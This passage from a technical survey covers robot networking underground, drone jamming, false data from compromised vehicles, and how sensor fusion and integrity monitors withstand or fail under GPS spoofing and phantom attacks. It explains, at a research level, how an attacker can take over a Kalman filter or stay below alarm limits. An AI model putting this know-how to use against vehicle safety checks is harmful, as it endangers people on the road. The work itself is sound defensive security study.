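$$L(d) = 34 + 38.3\,\log_{10} d,$$

where $L$ is the loss in decibels and $d$ is the distance in metres. Each doubling then costs 11.5 dB. Between 10 and 100 metres, the signal weakens by a factor of about 6,800, compared with 100 in open space.

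Walls also reflect the signal, so several copies reach the receiver along paths of different lengths. Two equally strong copies cancel each other if one path is half a wavelength longer, which is 2.6 centimetres at 5.8 GHz, the frequency of CERBERUS's network. A robot can therefore lose the signal and regain it by moving a few centimetres. Reflections sometimes carry a signal round a corner, but Biggie and McGuire (2022), in *Heterogeneous Ground-Air Autonomous Vehicle Networking in Austere Environments*, found these paths unreliable underground, so their radios needed a direct line of sight. Similar problems occur in cities, where a drone with a clear link above the rooftops may lose it when it descends behind a building.

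Saboia and colleagues measured CoSTAR's network in a limestone mine and on the course of the Subterranean Challenge final. Range here means the greatest distance from the base at which a robot stayed in contact, with the help of relays.

| | Mine | Final, day 1 | Final, day 2 | Final, day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration time | 60 min | 30 min | 30 min | 60 min |
| Robots | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
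| Relays dropped | 13 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Range | 173 m | 70 m | 86 m | 68 m |
| Longest outage | 813 s | 49 s | 1,058 s | 98 s |
| Peak rate to base | 12 Mbit/s | 14 Mbit/s | 17 Mbit/s | 20 Mbit/s |

A robot that stays near the base never loses its link, so short outages do not necessarily mean a better network. The hour-long run on day 3 was probably the scored one, and the team's locomotion faults in that run may explain its short outages.

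### Sending less data

A lidar that records 300,000 points per second, at 16 bytes each, produces 4.8 megabytes per second, or about 38 Mbit/s. Six robots streaming such scans would need 230 Mbit/s, more than ten times the highest rate in the table. Robots therefore process the scans on board and send compressed submaps (maps of small areas) or only their poses. A pose of six four-byte numbers, sent ten times per second, takes less than 2 kbit/s.

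Team MARBLE at first sent complete maps, which delayed more urgent messages. Biggie and McGuire estimate that sending full maps once per second would have required 5.4 gigabytes, an average of 12 Mbit/s over an hour. The team's radios could carry only roughly 10 Mbit/s. The team switched to sending only the newly mapped parts, at a lower priority than object reports, robot status and commands. During the final, the base station received 125 megabytes.

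About 52 of those megabytes were heavily compressed camera images, which each robot sent once per second at the lowest priority. The images helped the supervisor steer through fog and find objects that the detection software had missed. The team later concluded that it had been cautious about bandwidth and left some unused. The software set priorities only within each robot, so one robot's images could still delay another's status messages.

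Some radios gain range by giving up almost all their bandwidth. In *Decentralized Multi-robot Exploration under Low-bandwidth Communications*, Bayer and Faigl used long-range modules that carry about 100 bytes per second from each robot underground. Raw lidar data would need 48,000 times as much, so the robots share only their positions. At each junction, a robot counts how many teammates have taken each branch and chooses among the least used ones.

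The method coordinated three four-legged robots even though more than half of the data packets were lost. Position messages are small enough to send repeatedly, and if half of all packets are lost at random, at least one of five copies arrives 97 per cent of the time. But the method assumes that all robots use the same coordinate frame, so if one robot's position estimate has drifted, its teammates may place it in the neighbouring tunnel.

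### Relays and return to contact

A relay in the middle of a link shortens both halves, but it usually has to receive and resend every message on the same channel, which halves the data rate. Whether it helps depends on how weak the direct link is. The highest possible data rate of a channel is

$$C = B\,\log_2(1 + \mathrm{SNR}),$$

where $B$ is the bandwidth and SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. Suppose the bandwidth is 20 MHz and the noise is as strong as the signal, so the direct link carries at most 20 Mbit/s. With the loss formula above, halving the distance makes the signal 14 times as strong. Each half can then carry 79 Mbit/s, or 39 after the relay's halving, so the relay almost doubles the rate. If the direct signal is already 100 times as strong as the noise, the same relay reduces the limit from 133 to 105 Mbit/s.

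In a field test of *REALMS2* (2025), a robot system for exploring the Moon, a relay midway improved the bandwidth of a robot at the 220-metre edge of its range. However, *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) reports that CSIRO Data61's first relay chain lost half its bandwidth at each hop, so five hops would leave about 3 per cent. The team tried alternating frequencies along the chain, then instead made the robots independent enough to work out of range and come back to report.

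In store-and-forward communication, a robot keeps its data until it reaches the network or meets another robot that can carry them. This makes fast reconnection more important than finding the best route. Biggie and McGuire's network reconnected in about one second, compared with ten for the open-source software they started from. If two robots are within sight of each other for 12 seconds, this leaves 11 seconds to transfer data instead of two.

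Stored data can also congest the network. According to *NeBula* (2021), CoSTAR's robots saved everything while out of range in the 2019 mine round and flooded the network when they returned. The team then developed CHORD, which prioritizes messages and guarantees delivery only for the important ones. *CHORD* (2021) reports that communication improved significantly in the power-plant round.

The next version, ACHORD, plans the robot's route using the amount of data waiting to be sent. When more than 300 kilobytes are waiting, the robot heads for the nearest place with a strong signal. It resumes exploring once the amount falls below 200 kilobytes. If the amount has not fallen after a minute at that place, the robot moves closer to the base. Saboia and colleagues also stopped requiring critical messages to arrive in order, and much less data piled up afterwards. However, they compared a day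 with six robots to a day with four, so the different number of robots may explain part of the reduction.

Returning to communication range leaves less time for exploration but protects the data. If a robot has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each minute and stays out of range for 20 minutes, it has an 18 per cent chance of failing before it can report. A teammate can reduce the loss. In one of CoSTAR's runs, a robot relayed data from another that was stuck out of range.

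Newer planners explicitly account for the travel needed to communicate. In *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (2026), each robot regularly simulates the trip to a place where it expects contact, and goes only if the trip is short. *RF-Modulated Adaptive Communication Improves Multi-Agent Robotic Exploration* (2026) also accounts for how much data the robot has to send. Its method shortened the distance travelled in three simulated caves. The simulations used a signal model based on measurements from real radios. *FlyKites* (2025) schedules meetings between pairs of robots, so that data pass from robot to robot until they reach the operator.

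### Merging maps over a poor link

To merge their maps, two robots must find places that both have visited. In Kimera-Multi, each robot does most of its mapping alone and sends short numerical summaries of its camera images. If two summaries match, one robot requests the details of the other's image and checks the geometry. The robots then correct their trajectories together, exchanging only the poses at shared places. They need no central server, and any group within radio range can work on its part of the map.

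Tian, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient and Distributed Multi-Robot Visual SLAM*, tested this with recordings of six to eight robots on and under the campus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They replayed the recordings on robots connected by a real wireless network. Even without deliberate disconnections, messages in the tunnels took up to about 8 seconds to arrive, and about 45 per cent of packets were lost.

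In a test where eight robots drove a combined 7.8 kilometres indoors and outdoors, the distributed system Kimera-Multi had a trajectory error of 7.7 metres, compared with 5.8 for a central server with the same data. Correcting the trajectories took an average of 174 seconds, against less than two on the server. The server is therefore the better choice when the network is good. When robots could communicate only with others within 75 metres, the distributed system had a lower error than the server for part of the run, because separated groups kept improving their maps. In a live test, three of eight robots failed, but the other five still produced reasonable trajectories.

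In the eight-robot test, only about 27 per cent of the matches between robots were accurate to within 10 centimetres and 10 degrees, so the system depends heavily on robust rejection of false matches. In the tunnels, sending image details for so many matches sometimes used most of the bandwidth and delayed the trajectory corrections.

Cooperative localisation can help a robot whose own sensors have failed. For example, smoke might leave one robot with a position uncertainty of 5 metres, while a teammate in clear air has an uncertainty of 0.2 metres. If a radio measures their separation to 0.1 metres, the first robot's uncertainty falls to about 0.22 metres along the line between them. It stays at 5 metres across that line, so the robot needs a second teammate in another direction.

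Sharing estimates can also create false confidence. If two robots have independent estimates of the same position, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, their average has a standard deviation of 0.71 metres. If the robots then exchange these averages and treat them as independent again, the calculated standard deviation falls to 0.5 metres without any new measurement. The software has to record which information the estimates already share.

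The computers that support such a system can also fail. *Robotic Capabilities in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, 2026) describes tests in which services that robots used for radio-based relative positioning were shut down, and automatic restarts could maintain the quality of the positioning. In the thesis's comparison of messaging software, CycloneDDS worked best over cable, while Zenoh was better suited to Wi-Fi and 4G. A team that tests only over cable in the laboratory could therefore choose the wrong software for robots that communicate wirelessly.

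### Jamming of drone control links

Jamming a control link works like jamming GNSS, but the wanted signal comes from a nearby transmitter and is usually much stronger. The result depends on how far the jammer and the operator are from the drone. In open space, if both transmit at the same power and the jammer is half as far away, its signal arrives four times as strong. A drone is therefore most vulnerable far from its operator. Jamming affects receivers, so interference near the operator may block the video while the drone still receives commands.

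Software can often distinguish jamming from distance, because jamming raises the noise and distance weakens the signal. This matters when a robot moves to regain contact. ACHORD predicts the signal at each place but treats the noise there as constant. A jammer raises the noise, so the robot may travel to a place that its map wrongly marks as having good reception.

Frequency agility means changing channels often, in a pattern that outsiders cannot predict. If interference covers 8 of 80 channels, a message has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, and three copies on randomly chosen channels have a 0.1 per cent chance of all being lost. A jammer can cover all 80 channels, but each then receives only an eightieth of its total power. *Survey on Intentional Interference Techniques of GNSS Signals and Radio Links* (Dułowicz, Skokowski and Kelner) notes that interference sweeping across the band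 may also fail to disrupt a frequency-hopping link. A powerful jammer close to the drone can still block every channel.

A directional antenna strengthens the signal from one direction and weakens interference from others. It suits a base station better than a drone, which turns and tilts in flight, and it does little against a jammer in line with the wanted signal. A fibre-optic cable avoids radio interference. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes a wheeled robot that used such a cable in the first two rounds of the Subterranean Challenge. But a cable limits the robot's range and can snag on obstacles, so it is a poor choice for a drone flying through a forest.

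### Continuing without a human

The remaining defence is to make the robot independent of the link. Dułowicz and colleagues describe a commercial jammer that forces drones to land or return to their starting point. Jamming affects the mission much less if the drone can finish its task alone and navigate without GNSS.

CoSTAR's tests show that this independence lets robots travel long distances without constant contact with an operator. In the mine round, one robot drove 1.26 kilometres, including long periods out of contact, and came back into range at the end. In a volcanic cave, a four-legged robot completed four runs averaging 400 metres, and the operator's only input was to start each one.

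A test in *Underground Multi-robot Systems at Work* (2025) shows a more limited form of independence. One mining robot placed another and sent it a message to start work. The team cut the Wi-Fi after the message arrived, and the second robot finished its task without a connection, then reported when the connection returned. If the team had cut the Wi-Fi before the message arrived, the second robot would have kept waiting.

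A robot that loses communication also loses human help. *An Addendum to NeBula* reports that CoSTAR's robots tried to free themselves by restarting the planner and then wiggling. If that failed, they notified the supervisor and waited, which does not help without a communication link. The CERBERUS robot that met a closed barrier was stuck for the same reason. MARBLE's supervisor could not have spotted missed objects without receiving the images.

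When the link fails, people also lose the ability to stop the drone. If rescuers then enter a corridor, the crew cannot order it to leave. Before the flight, the crew can set a time limit, a boundary and a list of actions that need confirmation, but these limits cover only the dangers that someone anticipated. Letting a drone continue without a link is therefore easier to justify in an empty cave than above a busy street.

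### False data from other machines

In cooperative perception, vehicles share what their sensors detect, so one can warn another about a pedestrian hidden behind a van. They may share raw lidar points, the internal features of a neural network or a list of objects. An attacker who controls one vehicle can report a car that does not exist or free space where a person stands. Encryption and digital signatures stop outsiders from altering messages, but a compromised vehicle can sign false data with its own valid key.

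A vehicle that has not been compromised can also send false data. If its heading estimate is off by 3 degrees, an object 40 metres ahead appears about 2 metres to the side of its true position.

Consensus defences compare reports from several machines. Suppose five robots report the distance to a doorway. Three honest ones report 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 metres, and two dishonest ones report 50. The average is about 26 metres, but the median is 10.2. If one of the three honest robots were dishonest and also reported 50, the median would be 50. A group that uses the median therefore needs at least $2f+1$ members to tolerate $f$ dishonest ones.

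This assumes that everyone receives the same reports. Suppose robot C tells A to go left and B to go right. When A and B compare the orders they received, A cannot tell whether C gave two different orders or B is lying about what C said. Without signatures that prove who sent what, a group needs at least $3f+1$ members to guarantee agreement when $f$ of them are dishonest, so four robots can tolerate one dishonest member and seven can tolerate two. One attacker posing as several robots defeats both rules, so the system must verify identities before counting votes.

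The same problem affects shared maps. Kimera-Multi places a robot in the common frame if at least three matches support its position. Tian and colleagues tested failed robots but not compromised ones, and a compromised robot could send three false matches that agree with one another. Counting each robot once, however many matches it sends, would limit any single robot's influence.

A vehicle can also check its partners' data against its own sensors. It combines its data with those of a few randomly chosen partners and checks whether the result contradicts what it detects alone. If one of five partners sends falsified data, a random pair excludes that partner 60 per cent of the time, and five tries find such a pair with 99 per cent probability. If three of the five send falsified data, reaching the same probability takes 44 tries. The check can in principle work even when most partners send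 falsified data, but only where the vehicle's own view is good enough to reveal the contradiction.

Both kinds of defence are weakest where sharing is most useful. If only one car can see the pedestrian behind the van, no other car can confirm its report, and a majority vote would reject it. One way to limit the harm is to let an unconfirmed report slow the vehicle but never speed it up. A false report of a pedestrian could then cause needless braking, but a false report of a clear road would have no effect.

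## Whether more sensors make a robot safer

A single robot can expose a false sensor reading by comparing it with readings from its other sensors, just as a group of robots can expose a false report by comparing it with others. The usual argument for carrying several sensors relies on three assumptions, none of which holds in general: the sensors fail independently, an attacker can't deceive several at once, and sensor fusion, which combines their readings into one estimate, gives a bad sensor little weight.

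The argument also assumes that the software can still work if any one sensor fails. If a robot needs both its camera and its lidar, and each is unusable 1 per cent of the time, the robot is unusable almost 2 per cent of the time. The navigation agent VLFM had this weakness in the *NavTrust* tests, where it failed completely with noisy depth readings although its camera still worked.

### Shared causes of failure

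Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 per cent of obstacles, and a car brakes if either sensor detects one. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle 0.01 per cent of the time. Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as smoke. Both sensors then miss 0.1 per cent of obstacles for that reason and another 0.008 per cent by chance. The total is about 0.11 per cent, roughly eleven times the rate for independent misses.

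Adding a third sensor with the same weakness barely helps, because the shared cause still produces a joint failure rate of 0.1 per cent. Halving the rate of failures from shared causes lowers the joint rate to about 0.06 per cent. Designers can therefore gain more from a sensor that fails for different reasons than from another of the same kind, which is why radar was useful in the smoke-filled tunnel.

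Sensors can also fail together without sharing a fault, because some conditions are hard for both. Suppose it is foggy 2 per cent of the time, and each sensor independently misses 30 per cent of obstacles in fog and 0.4 per cent in clear air. Each still misses about 1 per cent overall, but the joint rate is

$$0.02 \times 0.3^2 + 0.98 \times 0.004^2 \approx 0.18\%.$$

That is 18 times the rate expected if the misses were independent. A developer who multiplies the two sensors' average miss rates will greatly underestimate how often both sensors miss. Counting joint misses directly, separately for each condition, avoids this mistake.

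Sensors can also fail together because of something they share inside the robot, such as a clock, power supply or computer. Fusion requires an exact measurement of each sensor's position and angle relative to the others. If a knock turns the lidar by one degree relative to the camera, its points land 0.7 metres to the side at a distance of 40 metres. The software may then match a pedestrian's lidar points with the camera's pixels of the wall behind, even though both sensors are working.

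### Deceiving several sensors at once

Deceiving a camera and a lidar together is harder than deceiving either alone. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, studied what happens if an attacker succeeds in deceiving both. They added a phantom car or pedestrian, 20 to 40 metres ahead, to each of 400 scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset. Each phantom was made of an image patch and a matching cluster of lidar points. The detector accepted 342 of the 400 phantoms (85.5 per cent), including 88 per cent of the cars and 83 per cent of the pedestrians.

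The study was entirely digital. It assumed the attacker could produce both false signals and did not model sunlight, camera filters or the timing of the lidar pulses. Timing alone would be difficult, because a car at 15 m/s moves 0.75 metres in 50 milliseconds, enough to separate the two false signals for a pedestrian-sized phantom.

The 85.5 per cent figure also does not show how much the coordination contributed, because Khan and Hasan did not test the image patch or the false lidar points alone. Their system used PointPillars, a detector originally designed for lidar data, so the false points might have been enough by themselves.

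In the *ATLAS* tests of lidar spoofing, a detector that used both lidar and a camera accepted as many stationary false cars as one of the lidar-only detectors did. A second sensor helps only if the software has learned to use its readings to override those of the first.

A single physical object can sometimes deceive several sensors without synchronisation, because all of them measure the same surface. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of 48 attack studies by Khan, Islam and Hasan, describes objects that interfere with camera, lidar and radar together. Only seven of the studies concerned attacks on sensor fusion, and only 15 included real-world tests. The survey also found that researchers often recommend fusion as a defence without testing it against the attack they demonstrated. Successful coordinated attacks are scarce, but this is weak evidence that they are impractical, because few studies have examined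 attacks on fusion and the survey attributes the scarcity partly to the cost and difficulty of the experiments.

There is better evidence for the more limited claim that sensor fusion makes systems more robust to attacks on one sensor. Benchmarks show this, according to the 2025 *SoK* survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, but attackers who adapt to the fusion method can still bias the result.

Sometimes one false signal reaches every receiver. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) considers drones that detect spoofing by comparing their relative positions. If spoofing shifts every drone by the same vector $d$, the comparison finds nothing, since

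$$(p_i + d) - (p_j + d) = p_i - p_j.$$

Giving a few trusted drones an independent absolute reference helps a swarm correct GNSS errors, but adding more drones does not. The swarm locates its other drones using relative measurements and the trusted drones' corrected positions. In one test, this reduced a GNSS error of about 10.1 metres to 0.39 metres for drones without their own reference. But the reference also drifts, which limits how small a shift the system can detect.

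### How a false GPS signal can take over

Even when an attacker deceives only one sensor, fusion may not give it little weight. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested the localisation software in Baidu's Apollo driving system. It combines GPS, lidar and IMU data in a Kalman filter, a state estimator that predicts the next position and then corrects the prediction with each measurement. In one dimension, a measurement that differs from the prediction by $\delta$ moves the estimate by

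$$K\delta, \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the variance of the prediction and $R$ is the variance assigned to the measurement. An outlier test discards measurements that differ from the prediction by more than about $1.96\sqrt{P+R}$.

Suppose the assumed standard deviation of GPS error is 0.1 metres. If the standard deviation of the filter's position estimate is 0.02 metres, the largest false shift that passes the test is 0.2 metres, and it moves the estimate by less than a centimetre. If the estimate's standard deviation is 0.2 metres, a false shift of 0.44 metres passes and moves the estimate by 35 centimetres. Greater uncertainty in the estimate therefore lets larger false shifts pass and gives them more weight.

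After accepting the false reading, the filter becomes overconfident and calculates a standard deviation of only 0.09 metres. If a correct lidar position arrives next, also with an assumed standard deviation of 0.1 metres, it differs from the filter's estimate by 0.35 metres, which exceeds the new limit of 0.26. The filter therefore discards the correct reading and keeps the false position.

Shen and colleagues found this pattern in a four-minute recording from a real drive, and called it a take-over effect. They searched for the largest position error that false GPS data could cause in each ten-second window. The error was under 50 centimetres in 71 per cent of windows, so fusion usually gave good protection. In the 14 per cent of windows where it exceeded two metres, the error grew exponentially and the filter eventually rejected lidar as an outlier. With noise-free simulated data, the error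 never exceeded 8 centimetres.

Take-over was most closely associated with either uncertainty in the filter's position estimate at the start or high uncertainty reported by the lidar software. Both arise from ordinary sensor noise and matching errors. Apollo's developers had reported an average accuracy of about 5 centimetres, but an average gives little information about these brief periods of uncertainty.

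The team then simulated attacks that exploited such periods on six recordings. With up to two minutes per attack, at least 97 per cent of attacks produced an error large enough to take the car off the road, and at least 91 per cent produced one large enough to put it in the oncoming lane. These figures used the attack settings that worked best on each recording. With settings chosen from other recordings, the success rates averaged 84 and 81 per cent.

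Shen and colleagues did not attack a real car, and Apollo's was the only production-grade fusion software they could obtain. Their results are strong evidence of a weakness in Apollo's 2020 design but don't show how many current vehicles share it. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) still treats the general problem as open. It warns that a false track can evade fusion filters if it stays consistent with the road network and the vehicle's motion.

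### Checking the position against lane markings

Apollo's cameras could see the lane markings, but the software relied on localisation alone to detect that the car had left its lane. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) developed a defence called LD³ that uses the markings as an independent check. It compares the camera's measurement of the car's sideways position in the lane with the fused estimate. Small differences are normal, so LD³ adds up only the amount by which each difference exceeds a tolerance, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

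On recorded drives, LD³ detected every attack and raised no false alarms. A check designed for small robots, which predicts motion from control commands, performed little better than random guessing on cars. A sideways error of less than half a metre can take a car out of its lane, and an error that small is hard to detect with an approximate model of the car's motion.

In simulation, cars that detected the attack but kept using the fused position while braking stopped across a lane line or hit a kerb or lane divider. LD³ instead combines the two sources and gives less weight to whichever would push the car further sideways. With this response, the cars stopped within their lane in all four driving scenarios, each run ten times.

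The team also tested a full-size vehicle at 2 and 4 m/s in a parking lot, where it stopped within 10 centimetres of the lane centre. They added errors to the position estimate rather than spoofing GPS, and took the lane lines from a map rather than the camera. The test therefore provides evidence for the steering response but little evidence about lane detection.

An attacker who knows the alarm limits could stay below them. Shen and colleagues calculate that this allows a sideways shift of 0.7 metres, or up to 1.14 metres on local roads during a rare, large error in lane detection. They consider both shifts safe because they are below an attack goal of 1.3 metres. However, the 2020 study put the shift needed to leave a local road at about 0.9 metres, so the margin may be smaller than it looks.

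LD³ does not work at junctions without markings, although only 15 of 1,813 simulated attacks reached their goal there. The team did not test an attack on GPS and lane detection at the same time. They argue that such an attack would be hard to coordinate because an attacker can't predict where the filter will be vulnerable.

### Fixed weights, switching and reliability-aware fusion

Designers can give each sensor a fixed weight, switch to the sensor that seems best, or adjust the weights continuously according to estimated reliability. If a lidar normally has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and GNSS has 0.3 metres, weighting by inverse variance gives lidar 90 per cent of the weight and GNSS 10 per cent. When the lidar software raises its estimate of the standard deviation to 0.6 metres in heavy rain, continuous adjustment changes the weights to 20 per cent for lidar and 80 per cent for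 GNSS.

The table shows the resulting position error in two cases. In the first, rain shifts the lidar position by a metre and the GNSS position is correct. In the second, spoofing shifts the GNSS position by a metre and the lidar position is correct despite the rain.

| Method | Rain shifts lidar | Spoofing shifts GNSS |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0.9 m | 0.1 m |
| Switching to the more certain sensor | 0 m | 1.0 m |
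| Reliability-aware weights | 0.2 m | 0.8 m |

The two methods that perform best in rain perform worst under spoofing, because both give more weight to the sensor that reports less uncertainty, and a spoofed signal can appear free of noise. A consistency test would not detect the false position in this case, because the larger lidar uncertainty makes differences of about 0.7 metres normal.

Fixed weights are safer in this example only because the attacker chose the sensor with the smaller weight. They also ignore evidence of smoke, rain or a blocked lens. Switching stops a failed sensor from affecting the estimate, but it discards any correct information that sensor still provides. An attacker may also be able to trigger the switch by degrading a healthy sensor. Reliability-aware fusion is usually the best choice for natural disturbances. Under attack, it needs a limit on how much weight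 one sensor can gain and a check that does not use the same signal, such as lane markings.

### The camera-only dispute

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies mainly on cameras, while Waymo's driverless taxis combine cameras, lidar and radar. Supporters of the camera-only approach argue that people drive using their eyes, that conflicting sensors introduce errors, and that extra sensors cost too much.

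Human driving is good evidence that visible light carries enough information for most roads, but it does not show that present cameras and software can extract that information as reliably as people do. People also crash in fog and glare. A camera-only car can compensate for poor visibility by slowing down. With a half-second delay and a braking deceleration of 7 m/s², a car at 25 m/s needs 57 metres to stop. If fog reduces its view to 40 metres, it has to slow to about 20 m/s.

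A car whose radar detects obstacles through the fog could drive faster, so in this example the extra sensor improves speed more than safety. This no longer holds if the camera software fails to detect that visibility has dropped. In 2024, US regulators opened an investigation into crashes of Tesla cars in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust.

The argument about conflicts holds for a car with two sensors. Suppose each sensor independently misses 1 per cent of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of empty scenes. If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, false alarms double to about 2 per cent. If it brakes only when both do, misses double to about 2 per cent. With three independent sensors, if the car brakes when at least two detect something, both rates fall to about 0.03 per cent.

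Supporters of lidar and radar can also reply that a robot without these sensors still makes the camera's errors but has one less way of noticing them. Lidar measures the shape of an obstacle even if the software has never learned to recognise it. In the nuScenes-C tests, simulated snow ruined a camera-only detector's score but hardly affected that of a camera-lidar detector. This suggests that lidar helps, but the comparison is far from fair because the detectors differed in much more than their sensors, including their training.

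Which sensor to add depends on the failure it should cover. Lidar helps most in darkness and radar in fog, though radar's coarse resolution makes it harder to tell a stopped car from a metal sign beside the road.

The cost of extra sensors can also affect safety. Suppose a cheap camera system prevents 40 per cent of crashes and a version with lidar prevents 50 per cent, but the higher price halves the number of cars that have it. Across all the cars that could have had the cheap system, the lidar version then prevents only 25 per cent of crashes. This is a serious argument against adding lidar to driver assistance in private cars, but a much weaker one for driverless taxis, where no human driver can correct the system's mistakes and operators can spread the cost over many trips.

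Crash records cannot yet settle the dispute. Khan and Hasan cite a US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration count of 617 crashes involving automated vehicles from July 2021 to May 2024. Calculating comparable crash rates would also require the distance driven, broken down by sensor set, road type and weather. Even then, comparing Tesla with Waymo would not separate the effect of the sensors from the effects of differences in maps, software, operating areas and human supervision.

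A direct test would compare the same vehicle design on the same roads with and without lidar or radar. If serious crashes happen once every 10 million kilometres and the extra sensor halves them, each fleet would need to drive about 470 million kilometres for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. A more practical first step would be to record all the sensors on ordinary drives, replay the data with one sensor removed, and publish the missed obstacles and false alarms for each type of weather.

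## Detecting failure and falling back

Even a robot with many sensors will sometimes lose track of its position or misjudge the scene. It then has to detect the failure in time and respond safely. Detection may come too late, and a response such as stopping can be more dangerous than carrying on.

### Alert limits and protection levels

The rescue drones in the integrity example have an alert limit of one metre and a time-to-alert of two seconds. Each drone's software computes a bound on the position error, called the protection level. If this bound exceeds the alert limit, the software declares the position unusable, even though the actual error may be small.

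If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the allowed risk is $p$, the protection level is

$$PL = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right)\sigma,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For a risk of one in ten million, the factor in front of $\sigma$ is 5.33, so a standard deviation of 0.3 metres gives a protection level of about 1.6 metres. The drone would have to reject this position, although its error is below one metre 99.9 per cent of the time. To use it, the drone would need a standard deviation below 0.19 metres.

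The software also needs a monitor to detect faults that the formula leaves out. A monitor can miss a fault or raise a false alarm, and raising its threshold makes false alarms rarer but missed faults more common. Suppose it compares the lidar and camera positions ten times per second, and they normally differ with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. With a threshold of 0.9 metres, it raises a false alarm about every 37 seconds and misses a two-metre fault in one check out of 8,000. With a threshold of 1.6 metres, false alarms come more than 11 days apart, but each check misses the same fault 9 per cent of the time.

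The monitor can run twenty checks within the two-second time-to-alert, so it would normally catch a lasting fault at either threshold. Detection is less certain if the noise changes slowly, because successive checks then repeat the same error.

The right time-to-alert depends on the vehicle. For one class of satellite-guided landing approach, civil aviation allows a horizontal error of up to 40 metres and requires a warning within six seconds if the error exceeds that. A car at 30 m/s travels 180 metres in that time.

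### Heavy tails and attackers

The factor of 5.33 depends on the far tail of the error distribution, which ordinary tests rarely sample. Suppose one position estimate in 1,000 comes from a bad match, and its error has a standard deviation of 3 metres instead of 0.3. The overall standard deviation rises only from 0.30 to 0.31 metres, which a routine accuracy test would barely detect. But the error now exceeds 1.6 metres about six times in 10,000, which is 6,000 times the allowed risk. To meet the allowed risk, the bound would have to be almost 12 metres.

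Engineers deal with heavy tails by overbounding, which means using a wider Gaussian whose tails cover those of the real errors. At this risk level, the example needs a standard deviation of 2.2 metres. However, the real tails are hard to know. To confirm a risk of one in ten million directly, at 95 per cent confidence, a team would need about 30 million independent measurements with no violations. Collecting them at one per second would take almost a year of continuous flying.

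An attacker chooses the error instead of drawing it from a distribution, so more data would not solve this problem. If a spoofing attack has a 50% chance of causing an undetected error beyond the alert limit, the total risk stays below one in ten million only if fewer than one flight in five million is attacked this way. Data from past flights can't establish that attacks are that rare, so a drone that may face attack also needs independent checks.

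### Checking satellites against each other

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) detects a faulty satellite from the receiver's own measurements. A receiver solves for four unknowns, so a fifth satellite provides a check, and a sixth usually lets it identify the faulty one.

After linearisation, the $n$ distance measurements are $y = Gx + \varepsilon$, where $x$ contains the position and clock error, $G$ describes the satellites' directions and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. The part of the measurements that no position can explain is

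$$r = \left(I - G(G^\top G)^{-1}G^\top\right)y.$$

Without a fault, $\lVert r\rVert^2/\sigma^2$ averages $n-4$. With eight satellites the average is 4, and an alarm threshold of about 28.5 gives one false alarm in 100,000 independent checks.

A newer form of RAIM also computes the position with each satellite left out in turn. Suppose the position without satellite 3 has a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, and the software raises an alarm if it differs from the full position by more than 4 metres. A fault in satellite 3 can't affect the position computed without it. If that fault has a probability of one in 10,000 and the allowed risk is one in ten million, the error in that position may exceed its bound once in 1,000 times, which puts the bound at 3.3 standard deviations, or 4.9 metres. Adding the 4-metre alarm threshold gives a protection level of 8.9 metres against this fault. The software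 repeats the calculation for every satellite and uses the largest result. A bound of this size can be good enough for an aircraft, but it is too large for a car with 0.85 metres to spare in its lane.

The basic method assumes that only one satellite fails at a time. Newer versions allow for several faults but still need a probability for each. If a spoofer shifts all the measurements consistently, by $Gd$ for some false displacement $d$, the residual $r$ does not change. RAIM then accepts the false position as valid, so receivers also need the spoofing detectors and antenna checks discussed earlier.

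### Extending the idea to cameras and lidar

Mismatched image points are far more common than faulty satellites, which complicates consistency checks even though a camera or lidar supplies hundreds of measurements instead of eight. If 5 per cent of 200 keypoints are wrong, ten are wrong at once, and there are about $2\times10^{16}$ ways to choose which ten to leave out. Software therefore has to discard outliers first or test whole groups of points, such as all those on one object. Its designers must then justify the rate they assume for the bad matches that remain.

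Mismatches also occur together. Points on one moving truck are consistent with each other, as are points matched to the wrong floor of a building. Repeated structures can make a protection level dangerously small. In the earlier example of a tunnel with identical steel ribs, 40 lidar points on the ribs, each with 2 cm of noise, give a calculated protection level of less than 2 cm along the tunnel, but the true error is 2 m if the scan has been matched to the wrong rib.

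Leaving out whole sensors, as Mukherjee and colleagues did in their smoke tests, is more practical because there are few sensors. A protection level for their system would have to allow for a front radar fault, which could corrupt all the radar estimates at once.

### Monitors for learned perception

A position estimate comes with a model of its errors. But when an object detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box from which to compute a residual, so developers use other evidence to detect the miss.

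One way to detect failure is to compare modules that should agree, as the lane-marking check LD³ does. Agreement is weak evidence that the modules are right when they share a camera or training data. A camera-only car could still detect some kinds of fog by comparing how far ahead it can detect lane markings with how far it normally does.

Other monitors detect unfamiliar inputs. They may measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training data, how much several networks' outputs differ, or how badly a network trained on normal data reconstructs the input. Mukherjee and colleagues' reconstruction monitor gave a warning 52 seconds before the lidar scans stopped, but it was tested on only one route, which is too little to reliably estimate how often it misses failures or raises false alarms.

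This approach assumes that dangerous inputs look unusual, but a detector may miss a dark-clothed pedestrian in an ordinary street. The monitor may also flag something unfamiliar but harmless, such as a new poster in a corridor. At ten images per second, a monitor that wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal images would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

Conformal prediction provides a bound without assuming a Gaussian distribution. The developer runs the model on $n$ calibration examples with known answers, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes the error at position

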